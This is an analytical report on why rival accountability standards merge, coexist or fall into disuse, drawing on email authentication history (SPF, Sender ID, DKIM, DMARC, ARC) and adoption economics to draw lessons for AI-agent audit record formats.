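# Why rival accountability standards converge or fragment: lessons from email, logging and content provenance for AI-agent audit records

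## What it means for accountability standards to converge or fragment

An accountability standard is a published format or rule for recording or disclosing conduct so that outsiders can check it. In a restaurant kitchen, for example, staff write the fridge temperature on a sheet at set hours, and the fishmonger labels each box with the boat, the port and the date of landing. The filled-in sheet is an audit trail, a time-ordered record of actions kept so that people can later reconstruct and judge what happened. The label records the fish's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people did to it on the way. The accountability standards are the rules that specify the sheet's columns and the facts the label must include, and they allow an inspector who has never visited the kitchen to read its records.

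Computing has several kinds of accountability records. Mail systems attach evidence of which server sent a message, software makers list the components inside a program, and camera companies attach signed histories to photographs. The newest case is the AI agent, a program built on a language model that sends messages, edits code or buys things on someone's behalf, often with nobody watching each step. In several of these fields, two or more groups published standards for the same job. Some of these standards merged, some have coexisted for years, and some were never adopted. Several groups now offer formats for the audit trails of AI agents, and it is not yet clear which of these outcomes to expect.

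### Four outcomes and three levels

Convergence means that rival standards for the same job are reduced to one because they merge, one wins, or a shared successor replaces them. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, a survey of how industries make their products work together, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) cite the dial-up modem, where a contest between two 56K designs ended in a compromise protocol with elements of both. Fragmentation means that two or more standards for the same job stay in use with no prospect of becoming one. For example, the mobile-phone systems CDMA and TDMA each ended up with a significant share of the world market.

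Layering happens when standards that seemed to be rivals turn out to do different jobs, and people use them together. Engineers conceived Bluetooth as a home networking standard, but people came to use Wi-Fi for that and Bluetooth for headsets and keyboards, and an ordinary laptop now has both.

The remaining outcome is disuse. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) reviews why some Internet protocols spread and others did not, and distinguishes three kinds of failure: no mainstream product supports the protocol, products support it but their owners leave it switched off, or it is running but no application relies on it. The paper suggests waiting five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure, which is a reason to be cautious about judging any format published in the last year or two.

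Describing how far a field's standards have converged requires three levels, which are format, use and consequence. Format is whether the job has one published specification or several. Use is what share of those who could produce or check the records do so. Consequence is what happens to someone whose record is missing or fails the check. For kitchen temperature records, these are the design of the sheet, how many kitchens fill it in and how many inspectors read it, and what happens to a kitchen that leaves it blank.

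A field can easily converge at one level without converging at another. It can settle on one format that hardly anyone uses, or keep two formats while its biggest customers reject anyone who supplies neither. Thaler and Aboba's list of failures goes no further than lack of use. That is enough for most protocols, since a file transfer works once both ends run the same software, but an accountability record has no effect until someone acts on it.

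### Who pays and who benefits

The economics of rival standards developed from studies of telephones, computers and video players. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) explains why these goods gain value as more people use them. A telephone on a larger network reaches more people, a popular computer attracts more software, and a popular car can be repaired at more garages. In each case, the buyer who joins the larger network also gets the benefit of its size.

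Accountability standards often separate those who do the work from those who benefit. When a kitchen keeps safety records, it pays for the staff time and the diner gets the safer meal. Thaler and Aboba found that protocols succeed most easily when those who must deploy them also gain most, a condition that records kept for outsiders tend not to meet. The record-keeper may also prefer that nobody check, a motive that doesn't arise with a plug or a disc format. Turcotte, Reinecke and den Hond (2013), in *Explaining variation in the multiplicity of private social and environmental regulation*, observe that firms typically prefer weaker commitments with minimal enforcement, while campaigning organisations want binding ones. A firm may therefore back a second standard because it is weaker, which makes the rivalry partly a dispute over how much checking there should be.

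The misalignment is a matter of degree. Turcotte and colleagues also describe how a common standard can benefit firms by protecting their industry's reputation from members who cut corners and by justifying a higher price. Logs help the companies that keep them find their own faults. Any prediction of adoption must therefore account for firms' private gains as well as their reluctance.

Partial adoption also makes a missing record hard to interpret. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) illustrates this with signed email. Bob receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. If every honest sender signed, Bob could treat it as a forgery. As long as some honest senders do not sign, he cannot tell whether the message is forged or Alice has simply not adopted the system. Accepting all unsigned mail would lose the main benefit of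 signing, and rejecting it all would cut him off from every non-adopter. Bob needs a secure way to learn whether Alice signs everything she sends, and in 2006 the Internet had no general one.

### The adoption threshold

A short formula captures most of this. Katz and Shapiro express a buyer's willingness to pay as a basic value plus a value that depends on the expected size of the network. Ozment and Schechter add a "compliance benefit", the fine or other cost that an adopter avoids under a mandate. Put together in their simplest form, these give a rule under which a firm adopts a standard if

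a + b·n + p ≥ c

Here a is the benefit the firm gets from the record on its own, b is the network benefit it gets from each other adopter, n is the number of other adopters, p is the penalty for not adopting and c is the cost. Rearranged, the firm waits until

n ≥ (c − a − p) / b

Suppose 100 identical firms each pay c = 10 to adopt a standard, which is worth a = 2 to a lone adopter and b = 0.1 more for each other firm that adopts. Without a penalty, each firm waits until (10 − 2)/0.1 = 80 others have adopted, so none goes first. Yet if all 100 adopted, each would receive 2 + 9.9 = 11.9 for its 10. Ozment and Schechter call this a bootstrapping problem, in which a group would gain if all its members moved, but none of them does.

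A penalty of 5 lowers the threshold to 30 adopters. A penalty of 8 removes it, since the first firm then adopts alone and the rest have no reason to wait. The penalty can be temporary, because once 80 firms have adopted, the remaining 20 would join without it. For the same reason, Ozment and Schechter suggest that a partial mandate, binding only enough users to reach the tipping point, can be enough.

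That comfortable result depends on the record-keepers being the ones who collect the network benefit. Suppose instead that b is zero, because only the checkers gain from wide use. A firm with a = 2 then needs a penalty of 8 however many others have adopted, and it stops keeping records when the penalty ends. Suppose, alternatively, that firms dislike being checked, so that a is −3. With c = 10 and b = 0.1, a firm waits for this many others:

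| Penalty p | Firm that gains a little from the record (a = 2) | Firm that would rather not be checked (a = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 130, which is more than exist |
| 5 | 30 | 80 |
| 8 | 0 | 50 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 |

The reluctant firms never adopt on their own, even if everyone else has. This is the clearest reason to track consequence separately from format, because for some record-keepers no improvement in the format can substitute for p.

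The straight line b·n is a simplification that can put the threshold too high or too low. Katz and Shapiro assume that each extra user adds less benefit than the one before, and Ozment and Schechter use a logarithmic curve with the same property. If the full benefit at universal adoption is the same, such a curve rises faster at the start, so fewer adopters are needed before the rest follow. With accountability records, much of the benefit often arrives late. Bob's unsigned mail, for example, becomes informative only when nearly all honest senders sign, so the real threshold may be higher than the formula gives.

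Expectations also matter, because firms decide based on how many adopters they expect. Katz and Shapiro show that a network can dominate simply because buyers expect it to. In the example, if every firm expected all the others to adopt, all 100 would do so with no penalty. Firms that move early bear the risk of being wrong. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) examined the move to a new standard when there is an installed base of users and software already committed to the old one. Early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the burden while the two standards are incompatible. This can keep a whole field on the old standard, an effect they call "excess inertia".

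### Two rival standards and a converter

A firm choosing between standards A and B gets a_A + b·n_A from the first and a_B + b·n_B from the second, and picks the larger. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built his model on linear payoffs of this kind. Two types of adopter arrive in random order, one preferring A and the other B. At first each adopter follows its own preference, and the lead shifts back and forth. Eventually a run of chance arrivals puts one technology so far ahead that even adopters who prefer the other choose the leader, and from then on everyone does. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that the winner need not be the more efficient technology and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge it.

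The typewriter keyboard is the usual example of convergence. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) reports that the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and that rival makers soon offered more sensible layouts. The industry was nonetheless settling on QWERTY by the middle of the 1890s, because typists had learned to touch-type on it and retraining them was expensive, while manufacturers could cheaply rearrange their keys. Farrell and Simcoe note that other economists dispute the evidence that QWERTY was inferior, but that dispute does not undermine David's explanation that the side with the higher cost of switching decides which standard survives.

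A converter, meaning software or a mapping that translates records from one standard into another, changes the sum. Let q be its quality, from 0 (no translation) to 1 (perfect translation). A firm on A now also gets the fraction q of the network benefit from B's users, and the same holds in reverse. Its totals are a_A + b(n_A + q·n_B) and a_B + b(n_B + q·n_A), and subtracting one from the other shows that A beats B when

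(a_A − a_B) + b(1 − q)(n_A − n_B) > 0

If A has 70 users and B has 30, with b = 0.1 as before, A's lead is worth 0.1 × 40 = 4 without a converter and 0.4 with one at q = 0.9. A firm that values B's better fit with its work at 3 would join A without the converter but stay with B with it. To attract that firm through numbers alone, A would need a lead of more than 30 users without the converter and more than 300 with it, and the second is impossible among 100 firms. A good converter therefore removes most of the pressure to merge.

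*The Economics of Networks*, a survey, summarises a 1992 model in which a system that mixes components through a converter works, but gives its user less benefit than a fully matched one. A q below 1 represents this loss. *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, an analysis of an incumbent and an entrant with rival products, finds that the two firms agree to supply converters cheaply unless network effects are very large, because converters soften the price competition between them. But Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. Farrell and Simcoe describe how Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games, and how Nintendo blocked it by asserting rights over an encryption chip in each game.

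A digital signature covers the exact data that someone signed, so converting a signed accountability record to another format breaks the signature unless the original is kept with the converted copy. Conversion can therefore preserve a record's information but weaken its value as evidence, and a single value of q may overstate how compatible two formats are.

### Seven candidate predictors

The formulas and the research behind them suggest seven conditions that might separate the fields that converged from those that fragmented or went unused.

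1. Gatekeepers: a party that many others must pass through, such as a dominant buyer or platform, can refuse those without a valid record and so raise p for everyone at once.
2. Early benefit to the adopter: a standard may spread more readily if the first firm to use it gains something before anyone else has joined, which is a high a in the formula.
3. Licence and control: firms may avoid a standard that someone else owns, and Thaler and Aboba report that industry often chooses a technology with no known patent claims even when it is technically inferior.
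4. Cost and strictness of the first version: Fransen and Conzelmann, in *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards?*, start from the expectation that a lenient first mover, the first standard to appear in its field, draws most firms in, while a stringent one gives some of them a reason to found a rival.
5. Split interests among the authors: the companies that write a standard may want different things from it, because they have different installed bases, patents or head starts to protect.
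6. Ease of conversion: the better the translation between two formats, the less either side loses by keeping its own.
7. Law, and whether it names one format: a legal mandate can require that a record exist and leave the format open, or it can specify the format as well.

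## SPF and Sender ID: two ways to authorise mail servers

Email is a useful first case for these predictors because two groups each designed a fix for the same weakness at about the same time, and one had applied for patents. The weakness is that a computer sending mail can claim any domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) as its own. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, describes this as a major obstacle to reducing spam.

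An email carries its sender's address in at least two places. The sending server first gives an envelope address, where failure notices go, in a command called MAIL FROM. It then sends the message itself, whose headers include the From line that the reader sees. A forger can put anything in either place but cannot easily disguise the IP address from which the sending server connects, so SPF and Sender ID both rely on that IP address.

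### Listing the permitted servers

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID both let the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server checks the connecting IP address against that list. The list is stored in the Domain Name System (DNS), the Internet's public directory of domain names, where only a domain's owner can add entries under its name. A forger who puts a bakery's address on a message therefore cannot add a server to the bakery's list.

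A bakery that owns bakery.example and sends all its mail from one server could publish this SPF record:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all`

The first term gives the version, the second permits one IP address, and the last makes every other address fail. The receiving server reads the terms from left to right and stops at the first match. An owner who isn't sure the list is complete can end the record with `~all`, which marks other servers as probably unauthorised, or `?all`, which leaves their status unspecified.

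### Envelope or header

Under SPF, the receiving server takes the domain from the MAIL FROM address, fetches that domain's record and looks for the connecting IP address in it. Under Sender ID, it can do the same with an address that it works out from the headers. Lyon (2006), in *Purported Responsible Address in E-Mail Messages*, calls this the "purported responsible address" (PRA), meaning the address of whoever most recently caused the message to be delivered. Mailing lists and forwarding services may add header lines when they pass a message on, so the server searches in this order and stops at the first line that is present and not blank:

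1. Resent-Sender
2. Resent-From
3. Sender
4. From

An extra rule covers messages that more than one service has resent. If the search ends at a line that appears more than once, or at one that does not contain exactly one usable address, the message has no PRA.

Suppose Alice at the bakery writes directly to Bob. She then posts to a mailing list for bakers, which sends Bob a copy from its own server. The list puts its own address on the envelope so that it receives failure notices, and leaves Alice's headers unchanged.

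| | Alice writes to Bob directly | Alice's post reaches Bob through the list |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting server | 192.0.2.10 | 198.51.100.7 |
| Envelope address | alice@bakery.example | bounces@list.example |
| From header | alice@bakery.example | alice@bakery.example |
| Record fetched under SPF | bakery.example | list.example |
| SPF result | pass | pass |
| Record fetched for the PRA | bakery.example | bakery.example |
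| PRA result | pass | fail |

The list's message is genuine, but it fails the PRA check because the bakery's record does not include the list's server. It would pass if the list added a Sender line with its own address, and *Sender ID* (Lyon and Wong, 2006) reported that most list software already did this. A message forwarded with its original envelope address fails SPF, but it passes the PRA check if the forwarding service adds a Resent-From line.

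The two checks also catch different forgeries. In *Behind The Curtain*, a June 2004 paper defending Sender ID, SPF's author Meng Weng Wong explained that the envelope check helps when a spammer forges an innocent domain and its owner receives the failure notices. The header check is more useful against fraud, because readers see headers but not envelopes. A fraudster can pass SPF by putting their own domain on the envelope and a bank's in the From line. But Lyon and Wong conceded that a message with a genuine Resent-From line and a forged From line could also pass the PRA check, unless mail programs displayed the address that the server had checked.

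Given what they do, SPF and Sender ID could have ended up layered. Sender ID even included the envelope check as an option, and receivers were expected to run that check, Sender ID's own check, or both.

### The attempt to merge them

Microsoft describes Sender ID as a combination of SPF and its own proposal, Caller ID for E-Mail. Wong's SPF supplied the record format, which domain owners were already using, and Caller ID supplied the header check. In 2004, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, took up the plan. The group, MARID ("MTA Authorization Records in DNS", where an MTA is a mail server), had until August to submit a standard. Wong's paper warned that "the public's distaste for kingmaking" made people less likely to adopt any licensed technology.

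On 24 August, in a disclosure posted by the IETF (2004), Microsoft declared an unpublished patent application that probably covered the Sender ID specifications and offered a royalty-free licence. Open-source developers objected to the other terms. In its open letter of 2 September, *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID* (2004), the Apache Software Foundation refused to add Sender ID to its spam filter, SpamAssassin, and quoted an analysis by the lawyer Larry Rosen. Anyone who receives open-source software may change it and pass it on with the same rights. Microsoft's licence was non-transferable, so anyone redistributing the software would need their own licence from the company. Rosen objected that this would reveal competitors' plans to Microsoft. The licence also covered only software that complied with the specification, whereas open-source licences allow any modification.

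Debian, which publishes a free operating system, rejected Sender ID two days later. Schulze (2004), in *Debian rejects Sender ID*, wrote that the Free Software Foundation and the maintainers of the Postfix, Exim and Courier mail servers had similar concerns.

InternetNews' *MARID Floats Sender ID Compromise* reported that MARID's co-chairs suggested separating the patented header check from the rest of the specification. On 11 September, one co-chair announced rough consensus that members should not ignore the patent claims and that they could not describe those claims, because the application was still secret (Newton, 2004, *IETF MARID WG Co-Chair Judgment of Consensus on Last Call*). Four days later AOL, a large Internet provider, withdrew its support for Sender ID and returned to SPF. According to Cover Pages (2004), AOL cited the IETF's concerns and the lukewarm response of open-source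 developers, though it would still publish Sender ID records.

The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which supervises the IETF's working groups, closed MARID on 22 September. Its notice, *WG Action* (2004), gives licensing as only part of the explanation. Members had disagreed from the start about what the record should contain and how receivers should check it, and they kept reopening questions that earlier compromises should have settled. The IESG recommended trying several proposals and reviewing the results. Within weeks, Microsoft and Wong returned with a new version. *Sender ID Rises From the Dead, Spooky Patent and All* (Seltzer, 2004) reported that it joined existing SPF records to the header check and satisfied AOL.

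### Two experiments and one set of records

In April 2006 the IETF published both protocols as "experimental", a status below that of a standard. The IESG attached a warning that there was no technical consensus and that attempts to reconcile the two had failed. It invited the community to watch both for two years.

Its main concern was a Sender ID rule. If a domain had published only a `v=spf1` record, receivers were to treat it as valid for the header check too. The bakery would have listed its servers with envelope addresses in mind, so Alice's post to the mailing list could fail at a receiver using Sender ID. To prevent this, the bakery would have to publish another record beginning `spf2.0/pra`, with either a correct list of servers or `?all`.

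This rule let Sender ID use SPF records, but not the reverse. It gave Sender ID nearly all of SPF's installed base from the first day, and domain owners who had never chosen Sender ID suffered when their records were translated badly. After the two years had passed, a participant sent a mailing-list message proposing to retire both protocols (IETF, *Reclassifying Sender ID and SPF as Historic*, 2009).

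### The 2012 assessment

The IETF published its conclusion in July 2012 as *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (RFC 6686; Kucherawy, 2012). It was based on measurements of what people had deployed, not on a comparison of the protocols' technical merits. Cisco and the Trusted Domain Project, a group that collects mail data, each looked up the DNS records of a large set of domains.

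| | Cisco | Trusted Domain Project |
|---|---|---|
| How the domains were chosen | Alexa's list of the most visited | Email seen by 23 hosts over 22 months |
| Domains queried | 1,000,000 | 278,353 |
| Records beginning `v=spf1` | 395,659 (39.6%) | 149,985 (53.9%) |
| Records beginning `spf2.0/` | 5,291 (0.5%) | 7,285 (2.6%) |

Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, ran a third survey of 100,000 domains and found records of one kind or the other at about 46% of them. An April draft of the assessment used an earlier Trusted Domain Project count of 256,295 domains and put the share of records asking for Sender ID processing at under 5%, while the final version puts it at under 3%. The difference is mostly due to the denominator, since 7,285 is 2.6% of all the domains queried and 4.6% of those that returned a text record.

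These counts make Sender ID look weaker on the publishing side than it was. Lyon and Wong had told ordinary senders to publish a `v=spf1` record because it would serve both protocols. A domain without an `spf2.0/` record may therefore have been willing to let receivers run the header check.

Evidence about receivers is more telling but harder to collect, because outsiders cannot see which checks a server runs. Kucherawy relied partly on published lists of software. The Sender ID list, last updated in late 2007, had 13 commercial products and no free open-source ones, and at least one vendor had since dropped support. The SPF list had six libraries and 22 mail servers with SPF built in. The Trusted Domain Project also contacted 484,980 mail servers, of which 371,779 replied. Only 4.7% of those that replied offered SUBMITTER, an optional extension that lets a sender announce the PRA before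 transmitting the message. Of the servers offering it, 97% ran the same product.

The project also ran both checks on about 150,000 messages and got the same verdict in more than 95% of cases. Hotmail ran both on billions of messages, and the verdicts agreed only about 80% of the time. Kucherawy had no data on which protocol was right when they disagreed, and found no substantial gain in accuracy from using one over the other.

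SPF became a proposed standard in April 2014. The IETF's *Moving RFC 4405, RFC 4406, RFC 4407 (Sender-ID) to Historic* (2020) retired Sender ID because SPF remained in widespread use and Sender ID did not. The field had converged on one format, and about half the domains in the surveys used it, but Kitterman's SPF standard sets no rule for handling messages that fail the check, so each receiver still decided for itself. Wong had already described the resulting deadlock in 2004. Domain owners would hesitate to publish strict records until forwarding services adapted, and forwarding services had little reason to adapt until owners published them. Two later protocols, DKIM and DMARC, did much to change that.

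### Why Sender ID lost

Patents are the usual explanation, and they clearly harmed Sender ID in 2004, when its licence terms kept it out of widely used open-source mail software and contributed to AOL's withdrawal. Microsoft removed this obstacle in October 2006 by placing Sender ID under its Open Specification Promise (Microsoft, 2006). Microsoft's post *Interoperability By design* explained that this meant no royalties and no patent lawsuits over covered uses. It also estimated that about 36% of legitimate email was already arriving with the help of Sender ID. That figure probably includes mail from domains that had published only SPF records.

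A year after the promise, the list of Sender ID products still had no open-source entry. If the licence had been the only thing holding developers back, some of them should have added Sender ID by then. They may never have much wanted it, or the change may have come too late, because SPF had spread in the meantime. A forum post, Slashdot's *Microsoft Releases Patent on SenderID*, put the number of SPF records at 4.1 million in October 2006, up from about 1.7 million a year earlier, but gave no source. One episode cannot settle which explanation is right, but it does show that better licence terms are not always enough to revive a standard that developers have already passed over.

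Extra processing is a weaker explanation for Sender ID's low adoption. A server can run the SPF check as soon as it has the envelope address, but for Sender ID it normally needs the message headers to work out the PRA. The April draft of *Resolution of The SPF/Sender-ID Experiment* (Kucherawy, 2012) gave this as a likely reason for the low adoption, but the final version left it out. The SUBMITTER extension would have removed much of the extra work, but few servers offered it. Hotmail, which handled far more mail than most, had adopted Sender ID anyway, according to Virus Bulletin's *Sender ID specification released* (2006).

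SPF's head start mattered less than it seems, at least among domain owners, because Sender ID could read the same records, so n in the adoption formula was nearly the same for both protocols. The head start mattered more among receivers, who already had SPF software. Adding Sender ID would have changed their verdict on roughly 5% to 20% of messages, with no evidence that the new verdicts were better. Microsoft's promise lowered the cost c, but the extra benefit a was still close to zero. This seems the best explanation of why the promise did not lead to use, although the 2004 licence dispute helps explain why receivers already had SPF software.

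### A record type that hardly anyone looked up

SPF won even though one part of its design, a dedicated DNS record type, failed. DNS sorts its entries into numbered types, and SPF's developers had put their records in type 16, called TXT, which holds free text, because it was hard to get a new type approved in 2003. DNS experts and MARID's members preferred a dedicated type, and MARID's co-chairs expected later versions to abandon TXT. The IETF eventually assigned type 99.

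The 2006 specification said that a domain should publish both record types, TXT and type 99, and must publish at least one. Receivers could look up either. A domain that published only type 99 and a receiver that looked up only TXT therefore both complied, but the receiver would find no record. Kucherawy notes that the IETF missed this flaw because it published the text without proper review. The review was inadequate because MARID had collapsed and the IESG had released the rival documents "as is".

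The surveys found that few domains or receivers used the new type. Of the million domains Cisco surveyed, 397,511 returned a TXT record and 6,627 a type 99 record. Hardly any receivers queried type 99, and most of the queries came from one large provider. Some servers and firewalls dropped queries for types they did not recognise, and many web tools for editing DNS entries did not offer the new type. The TXT records already worked, so neither domain owners nor receivers gained anything by switching first.

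Kitterman's 2014 standard ended the transition by requiring TXT alone, but the software took longer to change. Two months later, Miller (2014) complained in *SPF RR type* that a new release of BIND, a widely used DNS server program, still reported an error when the type 99 record was missing.

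## DKIM and DMARC: how mailbox providers made authentication a condition of delivery

SPF checks an envelope address that readers never see, and it fails when a forwarding service relays a message with its original envelope. During the dispute over Sender ID, Yahoo and Cisco each proposed that the sending server sign the message instead, so that the evidence travels with it.

### One signature from two proposals

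Yahoo's DomainKeys and Cisco's Identified Internet Mail, which both appeared in 2004, put a digital signature in a message header. Under DomainKeys, the domain owner used the DNS to publish the key for checking the signature, whereas under Cisco's design the message carried its own key and the receiver asked the domain whether it had authorised that key. In June 2005 the companies announced a merged design, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), which combined Yahoo's use of the DNS with Cisco's method of signing headers. The IETF published DKIM as a proposed standard in May 2007 and gave DomainKeys historic status at the same time.

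Yahoo had patent claims on its design, as Microsoft had on Sender ID. But Yahoo offered developers either a royalty-free licence or the open-source GNU General Public License, so free mail software could include and redistribute DKIM. The companies also settled their differences before the IETF's working group started in 2006, whereas MARID had to negotiate a combined design itself within a few months.

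The two mergers also affected existing users differently. DKIM used a new header name for its signature, so a server could add both DomainKeys and DKIM signatures during the changeover. Many key records already published for DomainKeys also worked with DKIM, and reusing them caused no harm because a public key does the same job under both standards. Sender ID also reused records published for its rival, SPF, but for a check that their owners had not chosen. Because the mergers differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show how much the licence alone mattered.

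### What a DKIM signature shows

Suppose the bakery adopts DKIM and Alice writes to Bob.

1. The bakery creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key on its mail server and publishes the public key in the DNS, under a name such as `spring._domainkey.bakery.example`. The label "spring" is the selector, which allows the bakery to use several keys at once.
2. When Alice sends her message, the server computes a hash of the body, a short string that changes if the body changes. It signs the hash together with a chosen set of headers, always including From.
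3. The server adds a DKIM-Signature header containing the signature, the selector and the signing domain, `d=bakery.example`.
4. Bob's server fetches the public key and checks the signature against the message that arrived.

A valid signature shows that the bakery's domain takes some responsibility for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts. The check does not depend on which server delivered the message, so the signature survives simple forwarding, but it breaks if a mailing list adds a footer to the body.

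A DKIM signature alone proves little about the sender the recipient sees. A fraudster can write a bakery's address in the From line and sign with their own domain, and the signature will be valid. A missing signature also proves little, because an honest sender may not use DKIM, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues note in *From Matrix to Metrics*.

### Matching the visible sender

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) addresses both problems. The domain owner publishes a third DNS record, in which the bakery might put:

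`v=DMARC1; p=none; rua=mailto:reports@bakery.example`

The current specification, Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, sets out the check that a receiving server performs:

1. Take the domain from the From line and look for its DMARC record, under `_dmarc.bakery.example`. If there is none, look under the parent domains.
2. Run SPF and DKIM, and note every domain that passes.
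3. Compare those domains with the one in the From line. Under "relaxed" alignment, which nearly all owners use, they need only belong to the same organisation, so `mail.bakery.example` matches `bakery.example`. Under "strict" alignment they must be identical.
4. Pass the message if at least one domain matches. If none does, take the owner's policy, the `p` in the record, into account.

Here are the results for four messages, all with the bakery's address in the From line:

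| Message | Domain that passes SPF | Domain that passes DKIM | DMARC result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice writes to Bob directly | bakery.example | bakery.example | pass |
| Alice's post through a list that leaves it unchanged | list.example | bakery.example | pass |
| Alice's post through a list that adds a footer | list.example | none | fail |
| A fraudster's message | fraud.example | fraud.example | fail |

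SPF and DKIM both tie a message to a domain, but DMARC uses them as alternatives rather than rivals, since they fail in different circumstances. The combination is imperfect because some receivers check SPF first and reject any message that fails. Since the bakery's SPF record ends in `-all`, these receivers may reject its forwarded messages before checking the DKIM signature that would have passed.

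The domain owner chooses one of three policies for messages that fail the DMARC check. With `none`, the owner expresses no preference about how receivers handle them. With `quarantine`, the owner considers them suspicious, and receivers typically send them to spam. With `reject`, the owner considers the failure clear evidence that the use of the domain is invalid, and receivers can refuse the message.

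These are requests, and receivers make the final decision. Herr and Levine tell receivers not to refuse a message solely because the owner's policy is `reject` and, without other evidence, to treat it as though the policy were `quarantine`. According to the specification, however, few receivers take this care. Receivers must not change how they handle mail because of a `none` policy.

Receivers also send aggregate reports to the `rua` address, ideally every day, listing the sources that sent mail using the domain and whether it passed. The domain owner benefits from these reports early, even if it has asked nobody to block anything, because they reveal forgers and legitimate senders the owner had forgotten, such as an outside company that sends its invoices. Receivers can also send reports on individual failures, but many redact them heavily or do not send them, out of concern for users'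 privacy.

### An industry project that became a standard

In January 2012, a group of mailbox providers, banks and other large senders, including Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and PayPal, published DMARC as an industry project. The IETF set up a working group in August 2014, according to its log of the group's history, *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)*. RFC 7489 followed in March 2015, but it was only "informational" and, according to Verkh's *RFC 9989*, came from the industry consortium rather than a working group.

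The IETF replaced the earlier DMARC specification in May 2026 with three standards-track documents: RFC 9989 for the protocol, RFC 9990 for aggregate reports and RFC 9991 for failure reports. According to *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security*, by SIDN, which runs the Netherlands' .nl domain, most existing users will have little to change. SIDN lists a new test mode and a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist. The IETF also dropped the `pct` setting, which applied a policy to only a percentage of failing mail. DMARC records still begin with `DMARC1`. Länge and colleagues doubt the changes will have much effect soon.

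Governments and the largest mailbox providers made DMARC mandatory years before its specification was more than an informational document, so formal status played little part in its spread.

### Mailing lists and the retirement of ARC

In 2014 Yahoo and AOL changed their DMARC policies to `reject`, and their users' posts to mailing lists began to bounce. Herr and Levine report that all mailing-list software has since adopted workarounds, the simplest of which puts the list's own address in the From line. The policy change broke the deadlock Wong described in 2004, because two domain owners with very many users moved first and the lists had to adapt.

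The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was supposed to be a better solution. Suppose the bakers' list receives Alice's signed post. Before adding its footer, the list's server records that the post passed DMARC and signs that record. Bob's server sees that the message now fails DMARC, but it can read the list's record and accept the message anyway. If there are several intermediaries, each adds its own signed record to the chain. The IETF published ARC as an experiment in *RFC 8617 on The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (July 2019).

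Adams and Levine proposed ending the experiment in *Concluding the ARC Experiment* (2025), and in April 2026 the working group adopted a revised draft, *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (2026). The cryptography worked, but a spammer can also sign a false statement, so the receiving server has to know which signers to trust. Even early adopters never built proper reputation systems for signers, and relied on lists of approved intermediaries that did not scale. A valid chain also did not show what an intermediary had changed. Adams and Levine summarize the lesson as "Signatures Are Not Trust", and it applies to any audit trail that several parties sign in turn.

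Accounts differ on how widely mail systems used ARC. The group's charter, quoted in the IETF's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts*, says ARC achieved "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact". In early 2026 a participant signing as Seth told the mailing list that there was evidence of strong adoption. Google's rules still call for ARC headers on forwarded and mailing-list messages. The charter gave the group until 30 November 2026 to request ARC's retirement. The intended successor is DKIM2, a new version of DKIM that would sign each message's source and destination and take over the useful parts of ARC.

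### The federal directive

The first large mandate came from the US government, which had authority over the domains concerned. In October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC record with a policy of at least `none` and a reporting address, and one year to reach `reject`.

*The Coverage Gap* (Mellafe, 2026) reports that DMARC adoption among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months, and later passed 99%. The figures come from the government's own compliance reporting and cover only about 440 domains. Still, a rise that large and fast is hard to attribute to anything but the directive.

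Mellafe also describes how Britain combined a mandate with a free service that monitors each domain's settings, and how the Netherlands requires central-government projects either to use DMARC or to explain publicly why they do not. Mellafe puts adoption at over 99% in Britain and over 95% in the Netherlands, but these figures may be unreliable, because a table in the same paper gives them as the share of organisations that publish a contact for reporting security flaws. Chile's government offers only voluntary advice, and Mellafe cites an estimate of about 12% adoption among government domains there in 2024.

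### What Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft required

Mailbox providers cannot give orders to domain owners, but they can refuse their mail. Kumaran (2023) announced in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail would set new conditions from February 2024 for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo backed the change and introduced similar rules, and Microsoft followed in May 2025.

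Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires bulk senders to use both SPF and DKIM, and the domain in the From line must align with at least one of them. Bulk senders also need a DMARC record, but a policy of `none` is enough. Länge and colleagues report that Yahoo and Microsoft set the same minimum, although Microsoft recommends `reject`. All three providers recommend a reporting address but don't require one.

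Gmail enforced its rules gradually, in a period that Proofpoint, an email security company, calls "soft enforcement". In November 2025 Google began to step up both temporary and permanent rejections. The penalties depend on the fault:

| Bulk sender's fault | Penalties that Google lists |
|---|---|
| Message fails SPF or DKIM | Temporary or permanent refusal, or the spam folder |
| From line aligns with neither SPF nor DKIM | Temporary or permanent refusal, or the spam folder |
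| No DMARC record | Loss of help with delivery problems |

Gmail also slows down mail from bulk senders without a DMARC record, according to a separate list of error codes. The list includes codes for permanent rejection over SPF, DKIM, encryption and server records, but not over a missing DMARC record. Gmail therefore rejects mail more clearly for failing the underlying checks than for lacking a DMARC record, and a sender that publishes a DMARC policy of `none` has met the requirement.

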